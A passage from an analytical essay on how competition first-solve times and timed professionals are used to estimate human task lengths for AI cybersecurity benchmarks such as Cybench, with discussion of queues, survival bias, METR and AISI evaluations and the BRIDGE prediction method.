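For the HackTheBox tasks, the reward for solving a particular challenge first may have been small. The prizes Hack The Box listed for the 2024 event, including $2,674 in cash for the winners, went to the top ten teams overall and to the best write-up. Eight teams solved every challenge, so their ranking presumably depended on speed across the whole list, and a team could win without being first on any particular challenge.

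### Waiting in the queue

The delays not counted so far can be much longer than the working times. In the competition that Bozdemir and colleagues studied, the median time to a team's first flag was 0.32 hours from its first launch but 13.6 hours from the start of the event. Most of the difference comes from teams that arrived late.

First-solve times don't include delays that long, though, because the fastest team is more likely to be one that started immediately. Of the 217 active teams, 40 captured their first flag within an hour of the start. In a big competition, some team almost certainly opens an easy challenge in the first few minutes, so the first-solve time includes almost no delay.

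Hard challenges are different because only a few teams can solve them, and those teams also have other challenges to work on. Schneider and colleagues describe the aim of a jeopardy competition as solving as many challenges as possible as fast as possible. A team with that aim will often start with the challenges it can solve quickly. In Bozdemir and colleagues' data, 73 of the 74 teams that solved the final challenge also solved at least nine of the other ten. The paper does not give the order, but many of those teams probably reached the final challenge late. A solve time measured from the start of the event would include their work on the earlier challenges.

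Two tasks from SekaiCTF 2023 show how this could affect Cybench. Noisy CRC has a first-solve time of about 36 minutes, and Noisier CRC, a harder version of the same idea, has one of about 86 minutes. If both opened together and the same team was first to solve each, working in order, it spent only about 50 minutes on the harder one and began with everything it had learned from the easier one. Someone who attempted only Noisier CRC might need more than 50 minutes, or even more than 86, so the recorded time could be too high or too low.

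Larger teams have shorter queues, and so do AI entrants that run several copies at once on different challenges. Anthropic gives running copies in parallel as part of the reason for Claude's speed in a HackTheBox contest. One player commenting on CTFtime thought the organisers had designed SekaiCTF 2023 for large teams.

Sleep also affects first-solve times. CTFtime's listed start time for SekaiCTF 2023 was a Friday at noon in New York, early evening in Berlin and midnight in Hong Kong. With teams all over the world, somebody is always awake, so for most challenges the time zone affects who comes first more than how long it takes. But if only ten teams in the world can solve a challenge, most of them may well be asleep when it opens. The first solve of Robust CBC took almost 25 hours, which included a night for every team that might have solved it. Some players sleep less during competitions.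 In *Hack The Box Cyber Apocalypse 2024*, tkh4ck recalls sometimes playing until 4 a.m. on the way to 24th place with 61 of 67 challenges solved.

A team can also wait to submit a flag it has found, to hide its progress from rivals. It would risk losing the bonus in competitions that reward first solves. Without such a bonus, withholding flags adds another delay that isn't visible on the scoreboard.

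### Challenges that nobody solved

The formula still works if some teams would never finish. Let p be the chance that a given team solves a challenge before the competition ends. With n teams, the chance that nobody solves it is (1 − p)^n. If 500 teams each have a 1-in-500 chance, then on average one team solves the challenge, but the chance that nobody does, leaving it without a first-solve time, is 0.998^500, or about 37%.

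According to Project SEKAI, only one team solved Obligatory Calc, a web challenge at SekaiCTF 2022. Its first-solve time is therefore that team's time, and if the team had spent the weekend on something else, the challenge would have no first-solve time. Console Port, at the other end of the same list, had 291 solves, so its first-solve time is the shortest of at least 291 solve times. Both would go into a benchmark as the same kind of measurement.

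Leaving out unsolved challenges makes a benchmark's times too short at the hard end. Among challenges that are almost too hard for the field, those where a team got lucky receive a time and the others are left out. Statisticians who study survival times routinely keep unfinished cases and record that they lasted longer than the observation period. A benchmark could likewise record an unsolved challenge as "longer than 48 hours" (or however long the competition lasted), provided that someone confirmed it had a solution.

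### Which distortions change the ranking

Taking logarithms of the lognormal formula gives

$$\ln(\text{median FST}) = \ln m + \sigma z_n$$

If every task had the same spread and the same number of capable teams, the second term would be a constant. All first-solve times would be too short by the same factor, for instance 20, and the ranking of tasks would be exactly right. The ranking also stays the same if elite players are twice as fast as ordinary professionals at everything. A common factor does, however, shorten every time horizon.

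A fixed delay also keeps challenges in the same order but distorts the distances between them. If every team spends ten minutes reading announcements before it starts, challenges that take 2 and 60 minutes get times of 12 and 70, and a thirtyfold difference shrinks to about sixfold. On a logarithmic scale, the delay shifts the times of easy challenges a lot but those of hard challenges very little.

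The ranking goes wrong when a distortion differs from task to task. With 500 teams, every 0.1 of extra spread shortens the expected first-solve time by about a quarter. A difference of 0.5, as between the invented tasks earlier, changes it by a factor of 4.5. Queues, prizes, the number of people who join in and the chance that somebody has seen the trick before also differ by task. None of these can be inferred from a first-solve time, so they can't be corrected for task by task.

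We can at least check whether the ranking of tasks by first-solve time looks badly out of order. Four Cybench cryptography tasks come from SekaiCTF 2022, and Project SEKAI gives a difficulty label and a solve count for each.

| Task | First-solve time | Teams that solved it | Organisers' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failproof | 1 h 0 min | 62 | Normal |
| Ezmaze | 3 h 24 min | 11 | Hard |
| Diffecient | 7 h 34 min | 7 | Hard |
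| Robust CBC | 24 h 54 min | 10 | Expert |

First-solve times and solve counts give the same order of difficulty for five of the six pairs of tasks, all except Diffecient and Robust CBC. The labels are consistent with the times. This is mildly reassuring, but four tasks are very few, and solve counts have some of the same problems as first-solve times (a challenge that teams leave until last will have both a late first solve and few solves). The factor of 25 between Failproof and Robust CBC probably reflects a real difference in difficulty. A factor of two between neighbouring tasks could easily be due to luck, a queue or one well-read player.

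## How well first-solve times predict what AI agents can solve

Zhang and colleagues were the first to compare first-solve times with AI results, when they released Cybench in 2024. Eight models attempted each of the 40 tasks once, without hints. An agent could take at most 15 steps, each consisting of one command and its output, and its memory held only the original instructions and the last three steps.

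Between them, the models solved 8 of the 11 tasks (73%) with first-solve times up to about 11 minutes. No model solved any of the other 29 tasks, whose first-solve times started at 20 minutes. Zhang and colleagues concluded that first-solve time strongly indicates how hard a task is for agents.

When each task that some model solved is paired with each task that no model solved, the solved task has the shorter first-solve time in 245 of the 256 pairs (96%). Random guessing would be right in about half the pairs.

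### The eleven easiest tasks

Most of that 96% comes from comparing tasks of a few minutes with tasks of an hour or more. Among the 11 easiest tasks, first-solve time predicted very little.

| Task | Competition | First-solve time | Models that solved it, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loot Stash | HackTheBox | 2 min | 6 |
| Urgent | HackTheBox | 4 min | 0 |
| Skilift | Glacier | 5 min | 2 |
| Flag Command | HackTheBox | 6 min | 2 |
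| Packed Away | HackTheBox | 6 min | 7 |
| It Has Begun | HackTheBox | 7 min | 1 |
| Dynastic | HackTheBox | 9 min | 8 |
| Missing Bits | Glacier | 9 min | 0 |
| Glacier Exchange | Glacier | 9 min | 0 |
| Primary Knowledge | HackTheBox | 11 min | 4 |
| Eval Me | SekaiCTF | 11 min | 1 |

The rank correlation between first-solve time and the number of successful models is about −0.2 here, where −1 would mean that the number of successful models always fell as the time rose. For example, every model solved Dynastic (first solved in nine minutes), but none solved Urgent (four minutes).

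Zhang and colleagues also write that most attempts at these tasks succeeded, but their results table lists 31 successes in 88 attempts, or 35%. The claim is true only of the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 7 of the 11 tasks.

The competition a task came from seems to matter too. Models succeeded in 28 of 56 attempts at the easy HackTheBox tasks, but in only 3 of 32 attempts at the easy tasks from Glacier and SekaiCTF. The HackTheBox times may well be too long, since they come from only eight teams. If so, a HackTheBox task listed at nine minutes would be easier than a Glacier task with the same listed time, which could explain the gap. But with only 11 tasks, the gap could also come from which tasks Zhang and colleagues happened to pick.

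Some failures had little to do with the puzzle. In Urgent, the agent has to find a flag in a saved email. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a different kind of terminal for this task, in one attempt it repeatedly left out the newline character that makes a command run, and needed eight more steps to correct this. On Robust CBC, the hardest task by first-solve time, the standard agent never connected to the task's server in the run they describe, so it never reached the cryptography that kept human teams busy for almost 25 hours. Its failure appears to confirm that tasks with long first-solve times are hard, but an agent with the same connection problem would also have failed a task with a five-minute first-solve time.

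All-or-nothing scoring also makes the boundary at 11 minutes look sharper than it is. Zhang and colleagues divided each task into smaller questions, or subtasks, such as which file contains the weakness, and scored the share that each model answered correctly. On average, models got 39% on the 11 easiest tasks and 22% on the other 29. Longer tasks were still harder by this measure, but agents were making some progress on many tasks that they could not finish. (Competitors had no such questions to guide them, so first-solve times fit these results less well.)

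### Two scores built on first-solve times

Besides the longest first-solve time that a model reached, which the Cybench leaderboard lists as "Most Difficult Task Solved", Zhang and colleagues calculated a weighted success rate, in which a task counts in proportion to the logarithm of its first-solve time:

$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{\sum_i s_i \log_2(\text{FST}_i)}{\sum_i \log_2(\text{FST}_i)}$$

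Here s_i is 1 if the model solved task i and 0 if it did not. With times in minutes, the formula reproduces the published scores. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x22b and Llama 3.1 405B each solved three tasks, two of which all three models solved. The third was the six-minute Flag Command for Gemini and the two-minute Loot Stash for the other two models, so Gemini scored 3.76% and the others each scored 3.05%.

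The weights depend on the unit of time. Robust CBC counts about ten times as much as Loot Stash when times are in minutes, but would count only 2.4 times as much if they were in seconds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score would then rise from 8.4% to about 13%, even though it solved no more tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that weighted and unweighted scores led to similar conclusions, because the models that solved harder tasks also solved more tasks. They suggest that the two scores might differ for a specialised agent that could solve a few extremely hard tasks but lacked breadth.

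The leaderboard's "most difficult task" score has a worse problem. It depends on a single task, so any error in that task's first-solve time changes the score directly. For instance, it is uncertain when the organisers released MOTP. Using a different release time changes GPT-4o's longest time with subtasks by four hours, but its weighted score only from 9.6% to about 10.6%.

A score set by the longest task an agent solves can also depend on one lucky attempt. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance per attempt of solving a long task. It will probably fail if it tries once, but ten attempts give it a 65% chance of at least one success, which would set its score. Because more attempts can raise the score but not lower it, agents' scores are comparable only if they had the same number of attempts.

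### From 11 minutes to 75

Later in 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, along with three older models. US AISI ran the Cybench part. It gave each agent ten attempts per task, 100 steps per attempt, and better tools, including a program for taking apart compiled software. In December, the institutes repeated the exercise for OpenAI's o1, with the same four models for comparison (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

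| Test | Attempts and steps | Best model's average success | Longest task solved | Shorter tasks that no model solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 attempt, 15 steps | 17.5% | 11 min | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet test | 10 attempts, 100 steps | 26.5% | 75 min | 9 |
| o1 test | 10 attempts, 100 steps | 34.5% | 75 min | 6 |

The jump from 11 to 75 minutes did not require new models, although it looks like rapid progress in AI. Zhang and colleagues had already tested two of the models in the first joint test, o1-preview and the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both had failed Urgent in the original experiment but now solved it in all ten attempts. They solved the 20-minute task Crushing, which no model had solved before, in eight and seven of ten attempts, respectively. Both also solved the 75-minute task, an exploitation challenge called Delulu, but only once each in ten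 attempts.

Luck over repeated attempts can explain why Delulu was solved, but not Urgent or Crushing, which a single attempt would usually have solved. US AISI and UK AISI found that cutting the step limit to 15 significantly lowered every agent's success rate, while cutting it from 100 to 50 lowered the new Claude's by less than one percentage point. US AISI had also fixed bugs in some of the tasks, which could have affected the results on a few of them.

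Delulu was the longest task solved by each of the four models in that test, although their average success rates ranged from 19.0% to 26.5%. The o1 model then solved 18 of the 40 tasks at least once, including three cryptography tasks that none of the others had solved. Delulu was still its longest, so its "most difficult task" score was no higher than theirs.

In the first of the two tests, no model solved Delulu more than twice in ten attempts. In the second, one of the same four comparison models solved it nine times. The institutes had changed their agent software between the tests, which is the most likely explanation for the difference. A task's difficulty for AI in a given year therefore depends partly on the software that connects the model to its tools.

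First-solve times still separated solved from unsolved tasks well. For o1, the solved task had the shorter time in 376 of 396 pairs of one solved and one unsolved task, or 95%. But this again depends heavily on the extremes, since o1 solved all 11 of the easiest tasks and none of the 16 that took people longer than 75 minutes. Among the 17 tasks between 32 minutes and about two hours, the solved task had the shorter time in 52 of 66 pairs, or 79%. That is clearly better than guessing, but predictions based on first-solve time of whether o1 would solve a particular one-hour task would often be wrong.

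As with the easiest tasks, the misses show that HackTheBox challenges were easier for agents than their first-solve times suggest. o1 solved Permuted, from HackTheBox, in all ten attempts and Network Tools, from SekaiCTF, in none, although both have first-solve times of 42 minutes. Across the tasks between 20 and 75 minutes, it solved four of the five from HackTheBox but only one of the six from Glacier and SekaiCTF, and it solved that one in just one of ten attempts. The sample is small, but it is the best evidence so far that the same first-solve time can indicate different levels of difficulty in different competitions.

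Like Zhang and colleagues, the institutes were cautious about comparing times between competitions. They called competitors' performance a rough and noisy proxy for how hard tasks are for people, and wanted more measurements of how long people take under controlled conditions.

### When most tasks are solved

The best Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, a post by Irregular, a company that tests AI models on hacking. Most of the increase came in the second half of 2025.

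These scores are not fully comparable. Irregular notes that some developers report results on only a subset of the tasks. If a developer leaves out three tasks that its agent would have failed, a score of 75% (30 of 40) rises to 81% (30 of 37). Irregular's chart also includes older scores that were adjusted downwards because the models' training data probably included solutions.

The November 2025 score doesn't show whether the remaining failures were still the tasks with long first-solve times. An agent that solved every task below three hours and none above would score 33 out of 40, or 82.5%, which is almost exactly the November 2025 figure. An agent that failed seven tasks scattered across the whole list would get the same score. Distinguishing the two requires results for each task, like those the institutes published for o1. The o1 results make a perfectly clean boundary unlikely, because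 in December 2024 o1 failed the 29-minute task SLCG in all ten attempts but solved the 75-minute Delulu every time.

As agents approach a full score, too few failures remain to locate the boundary of what they can solve, but the results still give a lower limit. An agent with a 65% chance of solving each of the seven tasks above three hours would solve all seven about 5% of the time, given one attempt at each. Solving all seven is therefore good evidence that an agent's chance of success on such tasks is above 65%, but weak evidence that it is above 95%. It is even weaker evidence about tasks that take a day, because the benchmark has only one, Robust CBC.

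A nearly solved benchmark can still separate small or cheap models from each other, or show how many steps an agent needs for tasks it always solves. An agent that solves a task in ten steps gets the same Cybench score as one that needs ninety, if both are allowed a hundred. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limit on agents' computing power changes the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and how fast the frontier seems to move.

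Evaluators have moved to harder tasks to compare the strongest models. On the hardest tier of Irregular's private set, success rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. AISI's basic tasks are saturated, as Cybench is. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that every frontier model had fully solved them since at least February 2026. The models still differed on AISI's expert tasks, where GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 48.6%. Saturation also affects suites with human times. A chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* gives very wide uncertainty for the time horizons of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, because the two models had solved nearly everything in AISI's suite.

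### Predicting first-solve times from AI results

All these tests check whether human times predict AI success. Liu and colleagues' BRIDGE method instead estimates how long a task takes people based on which models solve it.

The method has three steps:

1. Collect successes and failures from many models on five benchmarks, including Cybench and the METR tasks, and fit a single item response model to all of them, which puts every task's difficulty on one common scale.
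2. Take the METR tasks, whose human times come from individuals working alone, and fit a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time.
3. Use that line to convert the difficulty of each Cybench task into a predicted human time.

Each additional unit of difficulty for agents multiplies the predicted human time by 2.26. A Cybench task that agents find one unit harder than a typical 30-minute METR task therefore has a predicted human time of about 68 minutes, and one that they find two units harder has a predicted time of about 2 hours 33 minutes. These predictions are made without first-solve times, so comparing the two is a fair test.

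The predictions accounted for 45% of the variation in actual first-solve times (R² = 0.45), and 92.3% were within a factor of two of the actual time. On the METR tasks themselves, R² was 0.81. BRIDGE did better than a simpler method based on each task's raw success rate, which predicted times that were much too short.

Liu and colleagues don't state how many tasks the 92.3% covers. They kept only the Cybench tasks that at least one model had solved, so the total is at most 40. Only three totals in that range allow a percentage that rounds to 92.3%: 12 of 13, 24 of 26 and 36 of 39.

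The R² helps narrow down the number of tasks compared, assuming it was calculated on logarithms. First-solve times across the whole benchmark have a standard deviation of about a factor of four. If the comparison covered 39 tasks, an R² of 0.45 would leave typical errors of nearly a factor of three, which is hard to reconcile with 36 predictions landing within a factor of two. Thirteen tasks with fairly similar times would easily fit both figures, while 26 would barely fit. If there were 13 tasks, 12 of the 13 predictions were within a factor of two, and the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%.

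It is also easy to guess within a factor of two when the times are close together. Someone who guessed seven minutes for each of the 11 easiest Cybench tasks would be within a factor of two on ten of them. The R² of 0.45 is more informative and indicates a real but moderate relationship.

Dropping the unsolved tasks probably makes first-solve times look more predictive than they are. AI difficulty and human time disagree most when a task has a short first-solve time but goes unsolved by AI, as Urgent did in 2024. Liu and colleagues had a good reason to leave unsolved tasks out, because the item response model can't show whether a task that every model fails is slightly or far beyond them. But the comparison then covers only tasks that agents could already solve, and doesn't test whether the longest first-solve times are in proportion to AI difficulty.

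The step limit also affects the predicted human times. Liu and colleagues kept the original 15 steps for Cybench, while their own runs on the other benchmarks allowed up to 1,000. A tight limit makes tasks look harder, which lengthens the predicted times. With 100 steps, as in the institutes' tests, agents would have solved more of the tasks more often, and the predictions would have been shorter, possibly falling below the first-solve times instead of matching them.

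### Why a match does not make the times equal

Even if BRIDGE's predictions matched first-solve times perfectly, first-solve times might still differ from the times professionals need. BRIDGE's prediction for a Cybench task is, in effect, the human time for a METR task that is equally hard for agents. It equals the time a professional would need for the Cybench task only if hacking challenges and software tasks that take people equally long are also equally hard for agents.

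Suppose a professional needs four hours for a challenge that the fastest team in a competition solves in one. Suppose also that agents are relatively good at such challenges and solve this one about as often as a one-hour software task. BRIDGE would then predict one hour, which matches the first-solve time but is a quarter of the professional's time.

More generally, let T be the time a professional needs. The first-solve time is f × T, where f reflects the advantage of being the fastest of many teams. The prediction is g × T, where g is below 1 if CTF tasks are easier for agents than software tasks of the same human length, and above 1 if they are harder. A match between the two shows that f and g are roughly equal, but not that either is close to 1.

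There are reasons to expect g to be below 1. Zhang and colleagues note that CTF tasks usually involve a few files of tens to hundreds of lines, while real systems can have thousands of files. Small, self-contained problems probably suit agents. But many challenges depend on one unusual insight, and an agent that misses it may fail however long it works. Zhang and colleagues saw this on Robust CBC, where no model could build the attack even when told which technique to use.

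There is little data for estimating g. Of the nine models whose Cybench results went into BRIDGE, only GPT-4o also had results on the METR tasks. Otherwise, the Cybench and METR results are linked mainly through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs for agents to fix, which models from both groups had attempted. The item response model gives each AI model a single ability score for all tasks, so if the newer models had improved faster at hacking than at fixing bugs, it would rate the Cybench tasks as easier and predict shorter human times for them.

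A comparison in BRIDGE hints that f is well below 1. Liu and colleagues asked two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to estimate human times from the task descriptions. Both models ranked the tasks in roughly the right order, but their estimates were consistently longer than the first-solve times, so Liu and colleagues count the estimates as too long. However, they had asked for the time an experienced security researcher would need, working alone and without AI. Such a researcher should take longer than the fastest of several hundred teams, so the estimates may be closer than the first-solve times to the time that researcher would need. The estimates are weak evidence, because nobody had timed such a researcher on these tasks for the comparison.

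## Timing individuals: hired professionals and typical participants

An evaluator can measure how long a task takes professionals by hiring a few and timing them. This requires deciding whom to time, when to start and stop the clock, how to count people who fail, and how to combine several times into one number. With first-solve times, these choices are already fixed by how the competition was run.

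### Hiring people to be timed

METR recruits contractors for this work. Its job notice, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offers $100 an hour, plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour, for attempting tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Applicants qualify by doing well on a sample task and do not need formal credentials.

According to the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the people METR timed had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Those who attempted software tasks had more experience than those who attempted security tasks.

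Most of the longer tasks came from HCAST, a METR collection of cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning tasks, some of which are CTF challenges. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 of METR's tasks in 2025 took people between one and four hours, and most of those were CTF challenges or machine-learning engineering tasks. METR has therefore timed professionals on the same general kind of puzzle that Cybench uses.

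Each contractor gets the same instructions as the AI agent and works in the same computing environment. METR records the contractor's screen and audio to catch cheating, and forbids AI tools on HCAST tasks. It pays a bonus for success and another for finishing faster than others who attempt the task, so contractors are also racing to some extent, but against a handful of people instead of hundreds of teams. The contractor has no teammates to share the work and no other challenges to finish first. The recorded time is therefore much closer to one person's working time than a first-solve time is.

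A hired professional's time still includes some time that has little to do with the problem. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across all 50 attempts, they also spent over a quarter of their time relearning things they had once known, such as how to set up port forwarding. An experienced CTF player needs to do neither, because every competition accepts flags in much the same way and the player has used the same tools recently. For very short tasks, this alone could make a professional's time two or three times as long as a CTF player's.

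Timing hired professionals is expensive. The attempts used by Kwa and colleagues total 2,529 hours, which would cost about $250,000 at $100 an hour, before bonuses. They yielded 286 successes, excluding some tasks that take only seconds, or about one for every nine hours of paid work. At the same hourly pay and success rate, getting three successful times for each of Cybench's 40 tasks would cost roughly $100,000, and more if people failed more often.

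### What happens to the failures

Kwa and colleagues report 286 successes in about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks, or 62%. Elsewhere they count 558 attempts across HCAST and RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research tasks, which would make the success rate 51%. They calculate a task's human time from successful attempts only. Of the 97 HCAST tasks in the study, 76 had at least one usable time, and METR's researchers estimated times for the other 21.

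Dropping failed attempts makes the human times too short. If people stop working after a certain number of hours, only those for whom the task went well will have finished by then and have a solve time to count.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that professionals' times on a task are lognormal with σ = 0.78, the spread METR found among successful attempts, and that everyone stops after eight hours, the longest METR was willing to pay for. The figures below illustrate what an evaluator would record by averaging the successes as METR does.

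| Median time without a limit | Share who finish within 8 hours | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 h | 96% | 1.9 h |
| 4 h | 81% | 3.1 h |
| 8 h | 50% | 4.3 h |
| 16 h | 19% | 5.2 h |
| 32 h | 4% | 5.9 h |

The recorded time for a two-hour task is almost right. The 32-hour task takes people sixteen times as long, but its recorded time is only about three times as long. METR's real times understate long tasks less than this, because its researchers substitute an estimate when nobody finishes a task. The problem affects METR's times most on tasks that only a few people finish.

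In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Kwa acknowledges this bias and explains that treating the time spent on a failed attempt as a minimum solve time, as survival analysis does, would lengthen the measured times. METR decided against this method because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to AI. Some contractors lacked the expertise for a particular task, and others got bored or were interrupted.

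The pay scheme made this worse because METR rewarded successful attempts, so a contractor who was stuck could often earn more by guessing quickly, or giving up, and moving on to another task. When Kwa and colleagues fitted the contractors' results with the curve they use for AI agents, the contractors' 50% time horizon was about 1.5 hours, although METR would pay them for up to eight hours on each task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low, and it probably is, but it also means that on tasks much longer than 1.5 hours, METR's human time usually comes from a minority of the people who tried.

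First-solve times suffer less from this problem, because a team that gives up has almost no effect on who comes first.

### From several times to one number

If three people finish a task in one, two and eight hours, METR uses the geometric mean, the cube root of the three times multiplied together, which is about 2.5 hours. The ordinary average is 3.7 hours, and the first-solve time used in competitions is one hour. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because people's times are roughly lognormal and because it predicts AI performance better than the ordinary average does. METR says that switching to the ordinary average would lengthen the human times across its tasks by about 25%.

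Individual times vary a lot. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares attempts by different people at the same task and concludes that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's "true" length. One attempt at a task with a true length of two hours could easily take 40 minutes or six hours. Averaging several attempts reduces this error. METR's timed tasks average between three and four successes each, which by the same model should put 80% of the averaged times within a factor of about 1.7 of the true length.

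First-solve times do rather well by this standard. In the earlier example, with σ = 1 and a two-hour median, a randomly chosen team's time would fall between 23 minutes and more than ten hours 90% of the time, a 27-fold range. The fastest of 500 teams would finish in between 3 and 10 minutes equally often. If two similar fields attempted the same challenge, their first-solve times would probably be closer together than two professionals' times, although a first-solve time is a poor guide to how long the typical solver takes.

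Random error also puts some tasks at the top of the scale because the person timed was unusually slow. METR therefore thinks most of its longest tasks have recorded times that are too long. Dropping failed attempts causes the opposite error, and nobody knows which is larger. The same argument applies to Robust CBC, the longest task in Cybench, where part of the 25 hours may well be due to bad luck or a late start.

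### Which professionals

Which professionals are hired can affect the measured times more than how those times are averaged. METR acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at leading AI companies, would have been faster than its contractors.

For hacking challenges, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) gives average solve times by skill level. On the CorpoFeed challenge, beginners averaged 3.0 hours, intermediate players 1.7, advanced players 1.0 and experts 0.6. On the Nokia challenge, beginners averaged 5.1 hours and the expert time was 1.0. The samples are tiny, and the standard deviation of the beginners' times on Nokia exceeded their average. Still, a fivefold gap between beginners and experts on a single challenge is believable, and these times include only people who solved the challenge.

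Familiarity can make an even larger difference than general skill. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix real problems in METR's own software. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its human times probably overstate how long an expert needs in their day-to-day job. It suggests reading a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. The warning matters less for CTF challenges, because no player has worked on the challenge before and the files are usually small. However, a player who recognises the trick has an advantage comparable to an expert's familiarity with their own job.

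Professional experience also differs from CTF experience. Someone who has spent five years securing company networks may never have attacked a badly built cipher, and could need far longer to break one than a student who does it every weekend. The professional's time is more relevant for learning what an AI system could do in place of a security professional. But when a challenge resembles nothing in the professional's job, that time partly measures how long an intelligent person takes to learn an unfamiliar skill.

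### Estimates in place of timings

No evaluator has timed people on all of its tasks. AISI's narrow cyber suite consists of self-contained tasks that each test particular skills, such as reverse engineering or breaking into a web application. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* still used experts' estimates of how long these tasks take. By May 2026, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute had timed human experts on over a third of them and used estimates for the rest. The full suite had 96 tasks in July, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so the institute had probably timed experts on at least 33.

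AISI has the least data on the longest tasks, which matter most for the strongest AI systems. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and those six have few human timings. AISI accepts that other experts might have been faster or slower than the ones it timed, but considers human timings more objective than the alternatives.

METR has the same gap. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR's enlarged suite of 228 tasks has 31 that take people eight hours or more, and that METR has human timings for only five of these. Those five are probably the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, since the previous version had six long tasks with human timings and also six RE-Bench tasks. On the RE-Bench tasks, people worked for a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, and METR assigned each task a length of eight hours. If they are the same tasks, METR has no task above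 eight hours for which it timed people until they finished.

The timing evidence is better for tasks shorter than that. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) counts 96 tasks in the enlarged suite whose lengths come from timed attempts by skilled professionals.

METR checked the accuracy of estimates on tasks that also had timings, using estimates made before anyone was timed. It found that 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the task's true length, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt. An expert's estimate is therefore not much less accurate than one professional's actual time, and it costs far less. However, METR could make this comparison only on tasks that somebody had finished. Estimates are needed most for tasks that nobody has finished, and they could be much less accurate there.

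Estimates can err in either direction. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of tasks from banking, consulting and law, experts estimated how long the tasks would take, and different experts then carried out 96 of them. The average estimate was 1.70 hours and the average real time was 1.37, so the estimates were about a quarter too long. On the easiest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real software bugs, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took longer than the annotators had predicted.

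Solve times for hacking challenges seem particularly hard to estimate, because the person making the estimate usually knows the solution and doesn't have to search for it. MOTP may look like ten minutes' work to someone who already knows about the two mistakes in it. To correct for this, an expert has to imagine wrong approaches they never tried.

AISI also sorts its tasks by the experience they require, from "technical non-expert" through apprentice (roughly one to three years in cybersecurity) and practitioner (three to ten) to expert (ten or more). Sorting by experience can reverse the order that human solve times would give. A cryptography problem may require a specialist with ten years' experience but take that person only half an hour, while a routine search through log files could take a beginner a whole day.

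### Competition logs with a different clock

A competition can also provide something closer to an individual's solve time if the organisers record more than when flags are submitted. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Artem Petrov and Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research, an AI risk research group, used data from two competitions they worked on with Hack The Box in March 2025.

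| | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 14–16 March | 21–26 March |
| Challenges | 20, in cryptography and reverse engineering | 62, in many categories |
| Teams registered | 403 | 8,129 human teams |
| Teams that solved anything | 158 | 3,994 |
| Best AI agent | 19 solved, 20th place | 20 solved, 859th place |

Petrov and Volkov wanted AI to solve about half the challenges in AI vs. Humans, but four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20. The best human teams kept up with the agents' speed, which their players credited to long experience. But Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* reports that the median human team solved far fewer challenges than the AI teams.

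The best agents' results in AI vs. Humans included only one failure, so the event gave almost no information about the limit of their ability. Petrov and Volkov therefore estimated a time horizon from Cyber Apocalypse, where the agents failed most of the challenges. Cyber Apocalypse was harder partly because about two thirds of its challenges required contact with a remote machine, and Palisade's own agents had no proper way to do that.

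They took their timing method from Hack The Box, which rates the difficulty of challenges by how long the median participant takes. Timing starts when the participant first downloads the challenge's files or starts its server, and stops when they submit the flag. Time spent on other challenges beforehand doesn't count, and neither would Claude's late start in the AI vs. Humans event.

On this measure, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* found that AI could solve about half of the challenges that take people around an hour. The abstract describes those people as median CTF participants, but the main chart uses the median among the top 1% of human teams, and The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* gives the chart's result as 1.3 hours. The top 1% would be about 80 teams if it counts all teams that registered, or about 40 if it counts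 only those that solved something. Either way, these are strong players, so calling them median participants is misleading.

Petrov and Volkov also varied the share of teams they counted as expert and found that the horizon stayed within the same order of magnitude. This is only partly reassuring, because widening the group may have changed little simply because weaker teams rarely solve hard challenges, and a team that never submits a flag has no solve time to include. If 20 of 80 teams solve a challenge, the median solver is roughly the tenth fastest of the 80, and adding a thousand teams that all fail would not change that median. Participant medians therefore have the same problem with failures as METR's contractor times, and the problem is probably worse on the hardest challenges.

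### What the access clock leaves out

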